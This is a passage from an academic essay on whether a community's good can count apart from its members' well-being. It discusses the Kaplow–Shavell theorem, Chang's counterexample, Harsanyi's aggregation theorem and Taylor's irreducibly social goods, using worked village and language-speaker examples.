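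Kaplow and Shavell (2000), in *Notions of Fairness Versus the Pareto Principle*, also give a simpler argument that does not need continuity. Suppose everyone is in the same position, so any policy affects them all equally. If well-being alone favours one policy and some other consideration reverses the choice, everyone is worse off. Stay and Leave are an example. The argument covers fewer situations than the theorem, but it is awkward for holists because a common good might seem most important in a close community of equals.

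### Chang's counterexample

The assumption about a shared good is fairly safe, because it requires only one good that benefits everyone. Continuity is easier to question, and the legal scholar Chang (2000) rejected it in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*. He constructed a ranking that takes account of fairness and never violates the weak Pareto principle. He started from a crude ranking by fairness and let people waive their claim to the fairest state if they all preferred another one.

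The same method can use the group good. Let F with λ = 0.5 be the crude ranking, and suppose that holding Caro back slightly harms the village, so that *g* in Bind is 8 instead of 10. The scores are then 20 for Stay, 19 for Bind and 18 for Leave.

It would not work simply to follow the Pareto principle where it applies and F everywhere else. Leave would rank above Stay because everyone is better off in it, Stay would rank above Bind by 20 to 19, and Bind would rank above Leave by 19 to 18. That is a cycle. Chang's procedure avoids it by taking the states in a fixed order:

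- It begins with the state at the top of the crude ranking, which is Stay. If no other state were better for everyone, Stay would be the best state overall.
- Leave is better than Stay for everyone, so Leave moves above Stay.
- Bind is not better than Stay for everyone and has a lower score, so it goes below Stay.

The final order is Leave, Stay, Bind. If *g* in Bind is 10 again, Bind ties with Stay at the top of the crude ranking. No state is better than Bind for everyone, so Bind now comes first, followed by Leave and then Stay. The order has changed because the group good changed, while everyone's well-being stayed the same, so the ranking is not welfarist. But it still obeys the weak Pareto principle.

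Step 3 of the proof fails here because the ranking is discontinuous. Any improvement for everyone, however small, can lift a state above others that had been well ahead of it. Chang argues that discontinuity is no reason to reject a ranking, because even some welfarist rules are discontinuous. One is *leximin*, which compares the worst-off people in two states, then the next worst-off if those are tied. It ranks utilities of (4, 9) above (4, 8), but if both people in the second state gain any amount, the second state ranks higher.

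Kaplow and Shavell replied that someone who gives up continuity must let a gain of a billionth of a cent per person outweigh any amount of unfairness. If fairness can be traded for money at any finite rate, even a trillion to one, then continuity holds and so does their proof. Chang (2000), in *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian*, answered that fairness is set aside only if everyone agrees to it, and that fairness can still override any welfarist consideration when people's interests conflict.

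This answer leaves holists with a strange view, on which the group good can justify a large loss to one member but not a small loss shared by all. With *g* at 10 in Bind, the end of the village cannot outweigh a gain of one point each for Ana, Ben and Caro. But the village's survival is enough to rank Bind above Leave, even though Bind costs Caro five points and gives Ana and Ben one point each. This may be acceptable for fairness, which in Chang's view concerns how to weigh some people's welfare against that of others, but it is harder to see why a village's own good should work this way.

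Chang's procedure also makes the ranking of two states depend on whether a third is available. With *g* at 8 in Bind, Leave ranks above Bind as long as Stay is available. If Stay is unavailable, Bind is at the top of the crude ranking and no available state is better for everyone, so Bind ranks above Leave. Kaplow and Shavell call this kind of dependence absurd, since society would not choose the third state anyway.

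Chang defends it with an example from Amartya Sen, in which a prude and a less scrupulous man disagree about a book. The prude would prefer that nobody read it, but he would rather read it himself than let the other man read it. The other man wants to read it, but he would like even more to make the prude read it. At first, the other man does not know the book's language. The prude has a right not to read the book, so nobody reads it. If the other man then finds a dictionary, he has a right to read it. Both men prefer that the prude read it instead, so the prude agrees to. Adding the option that the other man reads the book has changed the ranking of the two original options, that nobody reads it and that the prude does, and this seems reasonable.

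But it seems reasonable because the prude gives up a right of his own. Ana, Ben and Caro can waive their own claims in the same way if they all want to leave. On the holist's view, though, the good of the village does not belong to them, so it isn't clear that they can waive it. Chang's counterexample shows that weak Pareto does not logically imply welfarism, but his reason for accepting such a ranking applies much better to individual rights than to the good of a group.

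### One society or many

Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003), in a comment with the same title as the 2001 article, made a different objection. The theorem deals with one society with a fixed *profile*, the economists' term for a list of people's utility functions. Social choice theorists usually define welfarism more strictly, requiring society to use the same function of utilities for every possible profile. A method could rank states by utilities alone within each profile but use other facts to choose which function of utilities to apply. To rule this out, Kaplow and Shavell would need further assumptions that connect different profiles.

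In a reply with the same title, Kaplow and Shavell (2004) agreed but said that the point was irrelevant to their purpose. Someone who thinks that the punishment should fit the crime wants this principle to affect decisions within a society, and would not be satisfied if it only explained why different societies weighed utilities differently.

Both sides are right about the mathematics. The theorem for a single profile has two parts. First, given continuity and the shared good, any ranking that obeys weak Pareto also obeys Pareto indifference, which means that it ranks two states equally if each person has the same utility in both. Second, welfarism follows from Pareto indifference by transitivity alone. Suppose that x and x′ have the same utilities, and so do y and y′. Society is indifferent within each pair, so it must rank x′ against y′ just as it ranks x against y. This argument uses only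 one profile. D'Aspremont's proof also needs an independence condition because it establishes a single function for all profiles.

The objection does give a holist a way to use facts about a group without violating the Pareto principle, because these facts can determine how much weight each person's well-being receives. Chang describes a more general version, in which fairness determines the shape of society's indifference curves. Kaplow and Shavell do not object to this on formal grounds. Their framework would even let society "give more to Joe because he is tall", though they think few such rules are plausible.

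Suppose Ana and Ben are the last two people who keep up the village's traditions, and a holist therefore gives their well-being three times the weight of Caro's. Stay then scores 35, Leave 42 and Bind 43. Leave would have come first with equal weights, so the fact about the village has changed the result. But no set of positive weights can put Stay above Leave, because everyone's well-being is higher in Leave.

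The weights must also be the same in every state that society compares. If everyone's well-being counted double in states where the village survived, Stay would score 30 and Leave 18, and the conflict would return. With fixed weights, the village's good can affect whose welfare matters more, but the destruction of the village never counts as a loss in itself. The holist also has to explain why Caro's well-being counts for a third as much as her neighbours'.

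### Smaller roles for the group good

A holist could instead rank states by the sum of well-being and use the group good *g* only to break ties. Revive would then rank above Leave, since both sums are 18. Like Chang's procedure, this rule satisfies weak Pareto by giving up continuity.

Kaplow and Shavell remark that they would not take seriously a notion of fairness that mattered only in exact ties. Holists have just as much reason to be dissatisfied with a group welfare term that only breaks ties. If the villagers together gained a thousandth of a point by leaving, the end of the village would not affect the ranking. Exact ties are so rare in practice that *g* would hardly ever matter.

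The pair of states in step 1 may also not exist. Perhaps a village can never end without changing somebody's utility, in which case *g* never varies while utilities stay fixed. A single loyal villager might be enough if utility stands for preferences and these include moral and political ones. Chang similarly points out that if one person always prefers the fair outcome, people can never unanimously prefer an unfair one. But this avoids the conflict with the Pareto principle only as long as there is such a person.

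It is also not enough for every difference in *g* to come with some difference in well-being. Stay, Leave and Bind have three different lists of well-being, so step 1 cannot start from these states alone, but F with λ = 0.5 still ranks Stay above Leave. The holist would have to keep λ below 0.3 as well. If *g* never varied independently of utilities, the group term would be as redundant as on the reductive view, even if it helped to explain why the ranking was correct.

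### Whether the Pareto principle applies

A holist can also accept the theorem and reject the Pareto principle, because the theorem establishes that certain conditions are inconsistent but not which one to give up. If a village matters for its own sake, its survival might be worth a small loss to everyone who lives there. The weak Pareto principle rules this out, so citing it against the holist assumes the point in dispute.

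In *Inequality* (1993), the philosopher Larry Temkin gives reasons to doubt the idea behind the Pareto principle, that one situation cannot be worse than another if it is worse for nobody. Temkin calls this idea "the Slogan". A common objection to equality relies on it. Making the better-off worse off without helping anyone increases equality, but it seems absurd to call the result better in any way. Temkin replies that the result is better in one respect, though it may be much worse overall because equality is not all that matters.

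Desert offers a closer parallel to the group good. Temkin thinks there is something bad about a world in which wicked people do better than saints, even if this is worse for no one. Suppose saints have utility 6 and sinners 3 in one world, while saints have 7 and sinners 9 in another. Everyone is better off in the second world, but it seems worse in one respect. Desert, unlike equality, cannot be determined from the list of utilities alone, so it is a non-welfarist consideration, as *g* is. If it has any continuous weight in an overall judgment, the Kaplow–Shavell theorem applies to it too.

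Temkin also appeals to Derek Parfit's non-identity problem. If we use up the world's resources, future people may live worse lives, but they may be different people from those who would have existed otherwise. Using up the resources then seems bad even though it is worse for none of them. This is a powerful objection to the Slogan, but it does not help the holist much here, because Ana, Ben and Caro exist in every state and the weak Pareto principle compares how the same people do in each.

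Temkin's examples make it harder to reject a group good simply because no person benefits from it. They do not show that there is such a good, since desert is still about individuals. They also support a weaker claim than the holist needs, because someone can agree that Leave is worse than Stay in one respect and still think it is better overall.

An individualist can add that the same option is better for everyone affected. Kaplow and Shavell point out that many fairness principles seem to come from concern for people who might be treated unfairly, yet these same people lose when a principle makes everyone worse off. This criticism does not apply directly to the holist, who cares about the village as well as the villagers, but it does raise the question of who could complain. Every villager could complain about having to stay, but nobody could complain about leaving unless the village itself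 counts as somebody. If it does, it arguably belongs inside the Pareto condition along with its members.

The individualist can also explain why Stay is appealing without assuming any group good. Kaplow and Shavell suggest three reasons why people find principles of fairness attractive even if only well-being matters, and all three also apply to villages. First, people may have a taste for fairness, so that seeing it done makes them better off, and villagers may likewise be happier if their village survives. Second, fairness is often a good guide to what makes people better off, and so is keeping a community together. Third, teaching people to be fair is useful because they then behave better towards each other, and loyalty to a community can have the same effect.

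The well-being numbers in the example already include all these benefits, along with any grief the villagers would feel when the village ended. This is hard to keep in mind, because someone who imagines an abandoned village is likely to imagine homesick people too, and may then count their unhappiness as a loss to the village. So the intuition that Stay is better is weak evidence for a separate group good. It would be stronger evidence if people still had it after clearly understanding that Ana, Ben and Caro would all be better off elsewhere and would not miss the place.

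## Harsanyi's theorem, and counting a group as a further member

A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi helps show what including a village in the Pareto principle alongside its members would involve. Harsanyi meant the theorem as a defence of utilitarianism and deliberately excluded groups, but his mathematics doesn't require the members of a society to be people.

### The theorem and its premises

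Harsanyi's theorem is about risk. In economics, a *lottery* gives a probability to each of several social states, for example a 50% chance of Stay and a 50% chance of Leave. Under *expected utility theory*, the standard theory of choice between lotteries, each state has a number, and one lottery is better than another if it has a higher probability-weighted average of these numbers. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that such numbers exist for any ranking of lotteries that satisfies a few axioms. The most disputed axiom is *independence*, which says that if one lottery is better than another, it must still be better when each is mixed with the same chance of a third lottery. The numbers are called *vNM utilities*, after von Neumann and Morgenstern.

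Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, relied on three premises:

- Each person's ranking of lotteries satisfies the axioms.
- The social ranking of lotteries satisfies them too.
- If two lotteries are equally good for every person, they are equally good socially. This is Pareto indifference, applied to lotteries.

It follows that social utility has the form

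W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b,

where uᵢ is person *i*'s vNM utility, aᵢ is a fixed weight, and b is a constant that makes no difference to the ranking. With these premises alone, some weights could be negative. Danan et al., in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, add that no weight has to be negative if society must also rank one lottery at least as high as another whenever everyone does. A stricter Pareto condition, under which society prefers a lottery that is better for someone and worse for nobody, allows all the weights to be positive.

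Economists who followed Bergson had required only that W rise with each person's utility. Harsanyi's premises leave just one possible form, a weighted sum.

### Why the utilities add up

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) explains the proof with an example about fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least. Suppose Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry. The task is to find the moral value of this outcome, x, on a scale where both getting coconuts is 0 and both getting bananas is 1.

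1. Ann's utility for an apple, a, is a probability. It is the one that makes an apple exactly as good for her as a chance a of a banana and a coconut otherwise. Bob's utility for a strawberry, s, has the same definition.
2. Let w be the moral value of giving Ann a banana and Bob a coconut. If Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, only Ann's good is at stake, so giving her an apple is worth aw. Likewise, giving Bob a strawberry and Ann a coconut is worth sv, where v is the value of a banana for Bob and a coconut for Ann.
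3. Now compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob his strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Bob his strawberry and Ann a coconut. Each of them has the same 50% chance in both tosses. By Pareto indifference, the tosses are equally good.
4. The first toss is worth half of x, and the second is worth half of aw plus half of sv. Therefore x = aw + sv.

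The third step is the one that matters for groups. In the first toss Ann and Bob are either both lucky or both unlucky, while in the second exactly one of them is lucky. Society has to rank the two tosses as equally good, so its ranking cannot depend on how one person's luck is correlated with another's. Anyone who thinks this correlation matters has to reject the step that makes the utilities add up.

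### What Harsanyi meant by "individualistic ethics"

The theorem's individualism lies in its third premise. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk quote Harsanyi as excluding "the separate interests of a superindividual state or of impersonal cultural values", and he later called the premise the "individualism postulate". The theorem therefore assumes normative individualism about lotteries and derives its consequences, so it gives someone who believes that a village has a separate good no new reason to abandon that belief.

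Harsanyi was also an individualist about who judges social welfare. By "social" preferences he always meant one person's value judgments about social welfare, much as Bergson did in answering Buchanan. But he was flexible about which preferences count. Those who think consumers are irrational could replace people's actual preferences with the ones they would have if they were fully informed and reasoned carefully. They could even use the preferences people ought to have by some ethical standard, but he warned that this would remove most of the individualistic meaning. For example, an official who counted the village's survival as part of Caro's "true" good, whatever Caro herself wanted, would be using the formula without the ethics behind it.

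### Whether the utilities measure well-being

Amartya Sen and the economist John Weymark objected that Harsanyi had given no reason to think the vNM utilities summed in his theorem are the same as the well-being that utilitarians want to add up.

Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, show the difficulty with a bet. If someone prefers a 50% chance of $1,000 to $500 for certain, then

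u(1000) − u(500) > u(500) − u(0).

The inequality is only the original preference rearranged, so it does not imply that the second $500 would benefit the person more than the first. The person may benefit less from the second $500 and simply like taking risks.

The gap can change which state ranks best. In an example from Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, utility is the square root of well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each have a total utility of about 4.5, while one person with 10 units and another with 0 have a total of about 3.2, although total well-being is 10 in both cases. With utilities like these, the theorem supports *prioritarianism*, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. Sen was therefore right that the theorem does not establish utilitarianism by itself. But if people's levels of well-being are comparable and it makes no moral difference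 who has which level, the theorem does imply that the right attitude to risk within one life fixes the right attitude to inequality between lives.

Harsanyi never really accepted that there was a gap. He replied that Sen would use vNM utilities to choose policies and then refuse to call them welfare, which he described as a "camouflage operation". The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, suggests why the two men talked past each other. Harsanyi may have thought that a quantity is meaningful only if there is a way to measure it, and choices between lotteries provide one. Sen thought that introspection gives us an idea of the size of welfare gains, even without lotteries.

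Greaves accepts neither position. She argues tentatively that before decision theory the word "well-being" did not refer to any one quantity. People could say that one life was better than another without there being a fact about how much better. She compares this to the size of boxes. It may be obvious which of two boxes is bigger, but "twice the size" could mean twice the height or twice the volume. If well-being is like this, Harsanyi could use lotteries to fix its scale, because there was no independent quantity for the scale to misrepresent.

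This answers the charge that Harsanyi confused two things. It helps less in deciding how much inequality to tolerate, because whether the theorem favours utilitarianism or prioritarianism then depends partly on how we choose to use a word. We could also fix the scale in other ways, for example by asking how many years in a mediocre state are as good as one year in a good state, though that method assumes that an extra year is worth as much in a long life as in a short one.

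### Dying together or by lot

A small invented case illustrates a consequence of the proof's third step. Three people are the last speakers of a language, and each faces a one-in-three risk of death. In Together, all three die with a probability of one in three, and otherwise they all live. In Lot, exactly one of them dies, chosen by a fair draw. Suppose each speaker cares only about surviving, and two speakers are enough to keep the language community going.

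| Prospect | Each speaker's chance of survival | Expected deaths | Community's chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Lot | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |

The prospects are equally good for each speaker, so by Pareto indifference they are equally good socially. But the community is sure to survive only in Lot.

The case also shows that Harsanyi's premises exclude more than the Kaplow–Shavell theorem does. Let *g* be 1 if at least two speakers live and 0 otherwise. This group good depends only on what happens to the members, so it fits the reductive view, and Kaplow and Shavell's proof does not rule it out. But *g* stays the same when the first speaker dies and falls to zero when the second does. It is therefore not a weighted sum of the members' utilities, so under Harsanyi's premises society cannot give it any weight of its own.

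Someone could prefer Lot without believing in a group good. People who are *averse to catastrophe* would rather have deaths spread out than concentrated in one disaster, even if the expected number is the same. If the badness of an event is the square of the number of deaths, for instance, Together has an expected badness of 3 and Lot of 1. If the three people were strangers whose language had a million other speakers, catastrophe aversion would still favour Lot, but a group good would give no reason to prefer it, because the community would be safe either way.

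People who value equal outcomes have a reason to prefer Together, where the speakers all live or all die. If we judge each outcome by its worst-off person, counting survival as 1 and death as 0, Together has an expected value of 2/3 and Lot has 0. Mongin and Pivato report a related observation by the legal scholars Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico that policy-makers who care about equality of outcomes will typically spend more on risks that threaten everyone slightly and then strike a few people very badly. Such risks, which can include pandemics, terrorist attacks and natural disasters, are more like Lot. Sharing a fate may also be better for the people themselves. If the speakers are a family, each might rather die with the others than outlive one of them. But then they care about more than their own survival, and Together and Lot are no longer equally good for them.

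The preference for Lot is therefore ambiguous evidence for a group good. It may come from a general dislike of disasters, and concern for equality and family ties can both work against that preference.

### Fair chances and equal outcomes

The economist Peter Diamond made a different objection in 1967, concerning only individuals. In his example, a benefit worth 1 unit of utility can go to either A or B, but not both. Under the first policy a coin toss decides who gets it, and under the second A always gets it. Total expected utility is 1 in both cases, so with equal weights Harsanyi's formula gives the two policies the same value. Diamond thought the first policy was better because it gives B a "fair shake".

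Diamond rejects the second premise, that the social ranking satisfies expected utility theory. That theory implies that if it is equally good for A or for B to have the benefit, a coin toss between these outcomes is no better than either of them. Harsanyi replied that social judgments should meet ordinary standards of rationality, and Sen answered that the example was meant to test what those standards are. Harsanyi also replied that being born as A or as B is itself the result of a "great lottery of life", and he thought that a further draw has no special appeal once we take that lottery into account. This reply is unlikely to satisfy B, because B already knows the result of the first lottery.

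Diamond's kind of fairness cannot explain a preference for Lot over Together, because every speaker has the same chance in both. A defender of the language community can accept expected utility theory for society and reject Pareto indifference for lotteries. Some egalitarians do the same. In one of Mongin and Pivato's examples, a fair coin toss gives one of two people a utility of 9 and the other 81. In the alternative, the utilities are 25 and 64. The first gamble is better for both people, with an expected utility of 45 each against 44.5. But if we value equality of outcomes by adding the square roots of the utilities, the first scores 12 and the second 13 however the coin lands. An egalitarian who does this chooses the second gamble, although it is worse for both people when they enter it. One can reject the Pareto principle for lotteries in this way and still accept it for outcomes that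 are certain.

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome asks whether such cases involve anything beyond the good of individuals. He restates Harsanyi's premise in terms of people's good instead of their preferences, and calls it the *principle of personal good*. Two alternatives are equally good if they are equally good for each person, and one is better if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else. Suppose one coin toss gives two people either 2 each or 1 each, and another gives one of them 2 and the other 1. Each person faces the same odds in both tosses. An egalitarian will think the first toss is better, which seems to contradict the principle.

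Whether the principle of personal good survives depends on whether equality is a communal or an individual good. If it is communal, it belongs to the society as a whole, and the principle is false. Broome favours the individual reading, on which inequality is bad because it is unfair to the person who ends up with less. This unfairness harms that person, so the figure of 1 was too high. With the harm included, the second toss is worse for both people, and the principle survives.

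It is harder to treat the end of a language in this way. When two people receive unequal shares, the inequality can wrong the one who gets less. In the bad outcome of Together, all the speakers are dead, so we would have to say that the end of their language harms them beyond the harm of their deaths. Some people believe that events after death can harm the dead. Those who do not must either accept that Together and Lot are equally good or say that the community's survival is a communal good.

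### The village as a fourth member

A holist could respond by adding the group to the list of those with a good of their own. The construction that follows is an illustration and not part of Harsanyi's theory. Let *g* be the group's vNM utility, and widen the third premise so that two lotteries are equally good socially if they are equally good for every person *and* for the group. The proof then goes through with n + 1 members, and gives

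W = a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ + a_G g,

leaving out the constant. The mathematics is the same because the theorem uses nothing about a member except a ranking of lotteries. Economists already make use of this freedom. Mongin and Pivato mention an interpretation in which the "individuals" are successive generations and the weights serve as discount factors.

In the case of the three speakers, let each uᵢ be 1 for survival and 0 for death, with weights of 1, and let a_G be 0.5. Lot then scores 2.5 and Together about 2.33. If the shared risk in Together fell to 30%, every speaker would be safer in Together than in Lot, but Lot would still score higher, by 2.5 to 2.45.

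Apart from the name of the weight, this is the same formula as F in the previous section, but its justification is different. A holist wrote F down without deriving it, and it violated the weak Pareto principle. The new formula follows from premises that include a Pareto principle, and it never violates that principle, because the village is worse off in Leave than in Stay and so Leave is not better for every member. But this is only because the village now counts as a fourth member. Ana, Ben and Caro would all still be better off in Leave.

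To count as a further member, the group also needs a ranking of lotteries. *Individual preferences and social justice* quotes Harsanyi as defining each person's utility through "his personal preferences", and a language community has none. Broome's version is easier to extend because it needs only facts about which lotteries are better for the group, though these may be hard to find. The numbers in the village example are right only if a certain *g* of 5 is exactly as good for the village as an even chance of 10 or 0. Someone who thinks the end of a village is far worse than a decline will disagree, and must then change the numbers. For a person, we could look for other measures of well-being, such as years of good life or the intensity of pleasures, but few of these apply to a village.

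Groups that do have minds of a sort raise another problem, because the theorem assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. Mongin proved that if two people have different utilities and different probabilities, and agree on the ranking of at least one pair of prospects, then Harsanyi's premises contradict each other. Suppose, for example, that a project will pay one of two people 20 and cost the other 10, and that which of two events occurs determines who gains. Each thinks that the event that favours them has a probability of 60%. Both therefore expect to gain 8 and favour the project, but they can both expect that much only because they disagree about the probabilities. If a village council forms its own estimates of the risk of flooding, admitting the village as a member adds another set of beliefs that may differ from the residents'. A language community has no beliefs, so an observer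 can use their own probabilities to assess its good.

### A group good that is only an average

Suppose the village's good is just the average of its members' utilities. With a_G at 0.6, the group term is

0.6 × (u₁ + u₂ + u₃)/3 = 0.2u₁ + 0.2u₂ + 0.2u₃,

and if each person's own weight was 1, it is now 1.2. Stay and Bind rise from 15 to 18 and Leave from 18 to 21.6, so the ranking does not change at all. But if the villagers are part of a larger society, each of them now counts for a fifth more than an outsider who belongs to no group.

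The weights are also no longer meaningful, because different weights give the same ranking. Personal weights of 1 with a_G at 0.6 are equivalent to personal weights of 1.2 with a_G at zero, or personal weights of zero with a_G at 3.6. In the last case the formula looks entirely collectivist, although it is the sum of the members' utilities multiplied by a constant. According to Mongin and Pivato, the weights are unique only if no member's utility is a weighted sum of the others'. They are unique in the speakers' case because the community's survival is not a weighted sum of the members' survival.

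A related gap in Harsanyi's original proof matters more for groups than for people. The proof assumes that any outcome for one member can occur together with any outcome for another. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk consider this harmless because ethics can deal with situations that are merely logically possible. But it is not even logically possible for a language's community of speakers to flourish while all its speakers are dead. *More on Harsanyi's utilitarian cardinal welfare theorem* (1985) proves the theorem without this assumption.

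### Who sets the weight, and which groups count

For people, a natural way to fix the weights is to assume that it makes no moral difference who has which level of well-being. If so, it is just as good for Ana to have 7 and Ben 1 as the other way round, and their weights must be equal. To apply the same test to Ana and the village, we would have to compare a state in which Ana is at 5 and the village at 10 with one in which Ana is at 10 and the village at 5. This makes sense only if a village at 10 is exactly as well off as a person at 10. It is unclear what would make that true, just as it is with Lee's question about whether you are doing better than McDonald's.

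Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, insisted that we cannot add utilities unless they are in the same units. He thought that we could compare people because the same psychological laws apply to all of us. Differences in taste come from differences in genes, education and experience, so I can estimate how much you would enjoy a concert by allowing for how you differ from me. He admitted that the method may fail even among people, when someone claims to greatly enjoy a very esoteric kind of abstract art. The method cannot be applied to a village, because a village has no psychology.

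The weight a_G therefore has to come from the values of whoever is making the judgment. In his 1955 paper Harsanyi accepted something similar for people, since each observer could weight individuals differently. We can at least ask observers questions that reveal the weight they are using. In the speakers' case, Lot is exactly as good as a version of Together in which the shared risk of death is

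q = 1/(3 + a_G).

If a_G is zero, q is one in three. An observer who finds Lot as good as a shared risk of one in four gives a_G a value of 1, so the community's survival counts for as much as one speaker's life. Many people may want a smaller weight than they first had in mind once they see it compared with a life.

Harsanyi's theorem does not determine which groups to include as members. We must first decide which groups have a good that matters, on grounds such as those in the debate over consciousness. Under the stricter Pareto condition, every member's good must have positive weight, including a criminal gang's if the gang qualified as a member. Pareto indifference alone would allow a gang's good a weight of zero or less, but it would allow the same for a person's.

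This decision matters more when groups overlap. Suppose Ana and Ben also form a choir, whose good is the average of their utilities and whose weight is again 0.6. Ana and Ben now have weights of 1.5, Caro has 1.2, and a hermit has 1. People could therefore increase their influence on W by founding clubs. The number of possible groups also grows quickly with the number of people. Three people can form four groups of two or more, and ten can form 1,013. If every group had even a modest weight, the group terms could outweigh the individual ones.

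We can avoid all this for groups whose good is only an average of their members' good by leaving them out, since adjusting the members' own weights can produce any ranking that includes them. A group with a good of its own is more difficult. If a region does worse when one of its villages ends, the loss of the village lowers W through two terms, and an observer has to decide whether there were really two losses.

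### When the village outweighs Caro

With a_G at 0.5 and personal weights of 1, W ranks Bind above Leave by 20 to 18, as F did. Yet under Bind, Caro falls from 6 to 1, while Ana and Ben gain only one point each.

Critics of utilitarianism often complain that it lets small gains to many people outweigh a terrible loss to one. The result here is harder to defend, because the gains to Ana and Ben outweigh Caro's loss only when a benefit to the village is added. If defenders of the consciousness requirement are right, nothing can be good or bad for a village in the way that matters. Even someone who rejects that requirement might deny that Caro owes the village this much.

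Lowering a_G below 0.3 puts Leave ahead of Bind, but it offers no general protection, because a more important group could have a larger *g*. Limiting the whole group term would be safer. If a_G g can never vary by more than two points, W will never rank one state above another when the people's total well-being is more than two points lower in the first. Caro could still lose a great deal if her neighbours gained enough.

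Giving priority to the worse-off helps more directly, and Harsanyi's theorem allows it. If each person's utility is the square root of their well-being, and a_G is rescaled so that a unit of *g* is still worth about half a point of well-being to someone at 6, Stay scores about 7.73, Leave 7.35 and Bind 7.31. The village's survival still justifies a small sacrifice by everyone, but no longer a large one by Caro. Leave beats Bind only narrowly, though, and a slightly larger weight on the village would reverse their order.

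A firmer safeguard is a floor, such as a rule that nobody may fall below 4 for the sake of the village. If this rule is part of the social ranking, it conflicts with the continuity axiom of expected utility theory, because no benefit to the village could outweigh even a one-in-a-billion chance of Caro falling below the floor. Almost any policy carries some such chance. The rule works better as a limit on what officials may do, with W ranking only the options that remain. This rules out Bind, and W ranks Stay above Leave by 20 to 18.

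But all three villagers would be better off in Leave, so the floor does not prevent officials from keeping everyone in the village for the village's sake. Preventing that also requires giving each villager a right to leave. Under that right, officials who accept the ranking could still spend money on a school or a bus service to make people want to stay, but they could not stop Caro from going.

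## Placing community inside individual welfare

An individualist can protect the village without giving its good a separate term or making it a fourth member. If Ana, Ben and Caro care about the village, how it does can count as part of how well each of them is doing:

vᵢ = uᵢ + βg.

Here β (beta) is the number of points that each unit of the group good adds for each person. The villagers' figures have so far included everything that the village's fate did to them. From here on, uᵢ leaves the village's fortunes out, and vᵢ includes them. With β = 0.2, the three states look like this:

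| Social state | Ana (v) | Ben (v) | Caro (v) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 7 | 7 | 7 | 21 |
| Leave | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Bind | 9 | 9 | 3 | 21 |

Everyone now does better in Stay than in Leave, so keeping the village is better by the weak Pareto principle. This holds for any β above 0.1. Because society can rank the states using only the three v's, the ranking is welfarist and so doesn't conflict with the Pareto principle.

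Adding up the v's gives the sum of the u's plus 3βg, so the village's good has a total weight of 0.6. In the extension of Harsanyi's formula, an observer had to choose this weight. Here it comes from the villagers' own attachment, which many people will find more acceptable. But the formula assumes that whatever is good about a community is good for particular people, and the philosopher Charles Taylor argued that this is not always true.

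### Taylor on irreducibly social goods

Taylor presented "Irreducibly Social Goods" at a workshop in Canberra in 1986 and published it in 1990. In it, he attacks the view that every good is ultimately a good of individuals. Sadian reconstructs the argument in *Arguing from Identity* (2009), drawing on this paper and other writings by Taylor.

Taylor begins with goods that people can only produce together. No villager could build a dam alone, and a dam that protects Ana's house from floods protects Ben's too. Economists call such a dam a public good. But its benefit consists of Ana's safety, Ben's safety and Caro's safety, and each of them would be just as safe if they could somehow protect themselves without the others. Taylor calls goods like this, including armies and fire services, "convergent", and he accepts that economists can divide their value among individuals.

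Other goods depend on shared meanings. Taylor borrows the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure's distinction between a language and the individual acts of speaking it. A sentence has meaning only because there is a language, and the language survives only because people keep speaking it. Taylor thinks social practices work in much the same way. A cross on a piece of paper is a vote only where people understand what voting is, including the rule that nobody may coerce a voter.

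The same is true of many things that people value. Selfless heroism or authentic self-expression can appeal only to people whose culture has given them the idea of it. Taylor concludes that anyone who values these things must also value the culture, or at least the relevant parts of it, and not merely as a means. A culture is part of what makes an act heroic, whereas a dam causes safety that might have come about in some other way. According to Rothfork, in *Charles Taylor, Philosophical Arguments (1995) Notes, Questions & Answers & #7*, Taylor thinks that calling the culture a mere instrument "rests on a confusion" about means and ends.

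Taylor's last group of examples includes friendship and relations between equal citizens. Two neighbours may both know that the village school is going to close. When they talk about it, neither learns anything new, but the closure becomes something that concerns them together. Taylor calls this a common understanding, rather than two separate understandings that happen to match. Part of what friends value in a friendship is that they share such an understanding and both recognise that it is good. So friendship has value "to us", partly because it is for us. Taylor does not infer that the friends have a group mind, an idea he rejects.

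The argument shows that some goods cannot exist for one person alone, but it is less successful in showing that their value is not value for individuals. Suppose that a friendship adds 4 points to Ana's well-being and 4 to Ben's, and that both lose everything if either withdraws. We cannot sensibly say how many of the 8 points Ana produced, but we still know that she enjoys 4 of them. Since a social state includes what people understand together, Ana's utility can depend on the friendship without any term for the pair. In Sadian's own summary of Taylor, irreducibly social goods have inherent value to the individuals in a community. For there to be a separate group good, the friendship would have to be worth more than it is worth to Ana and Ben, and the argument about shared meanings does not imply this.

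The 1990 volume also printed a comment by John Broome, which appears in Broome (2023), *Publications to 5 July 2023*. Broome holds that inequality harms the person who gets less. An individualist might similarly answer Taylor that a friendship, though a relation between two people, benefits each of them. Others have defended Taylor's idea, including Gore (1997), whose *Irreducibly social goods and the informational basis of Amartya Sen's capability approach* used it to criticise Sen for judging states of affairs only by the properties of individuals.

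Taylor's argument is more awkward for the individualist when a culture disappears slowly. Suppose the people of a valley switch to a new language over several generations. Each generation has friends, heroes and poems in whatever language it speaks, so perhaps nobody is ever worse off. If Taylor is right, someone who loves the old poems must see the end of the language as a loss, yet it is hard to name anyone who suffers it. But Taylor's premise is only that people who value certain goods must value the culture behind them. It gives the valley's descendants no reason to mourn poems they don't care about.

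### Musgrave on community values

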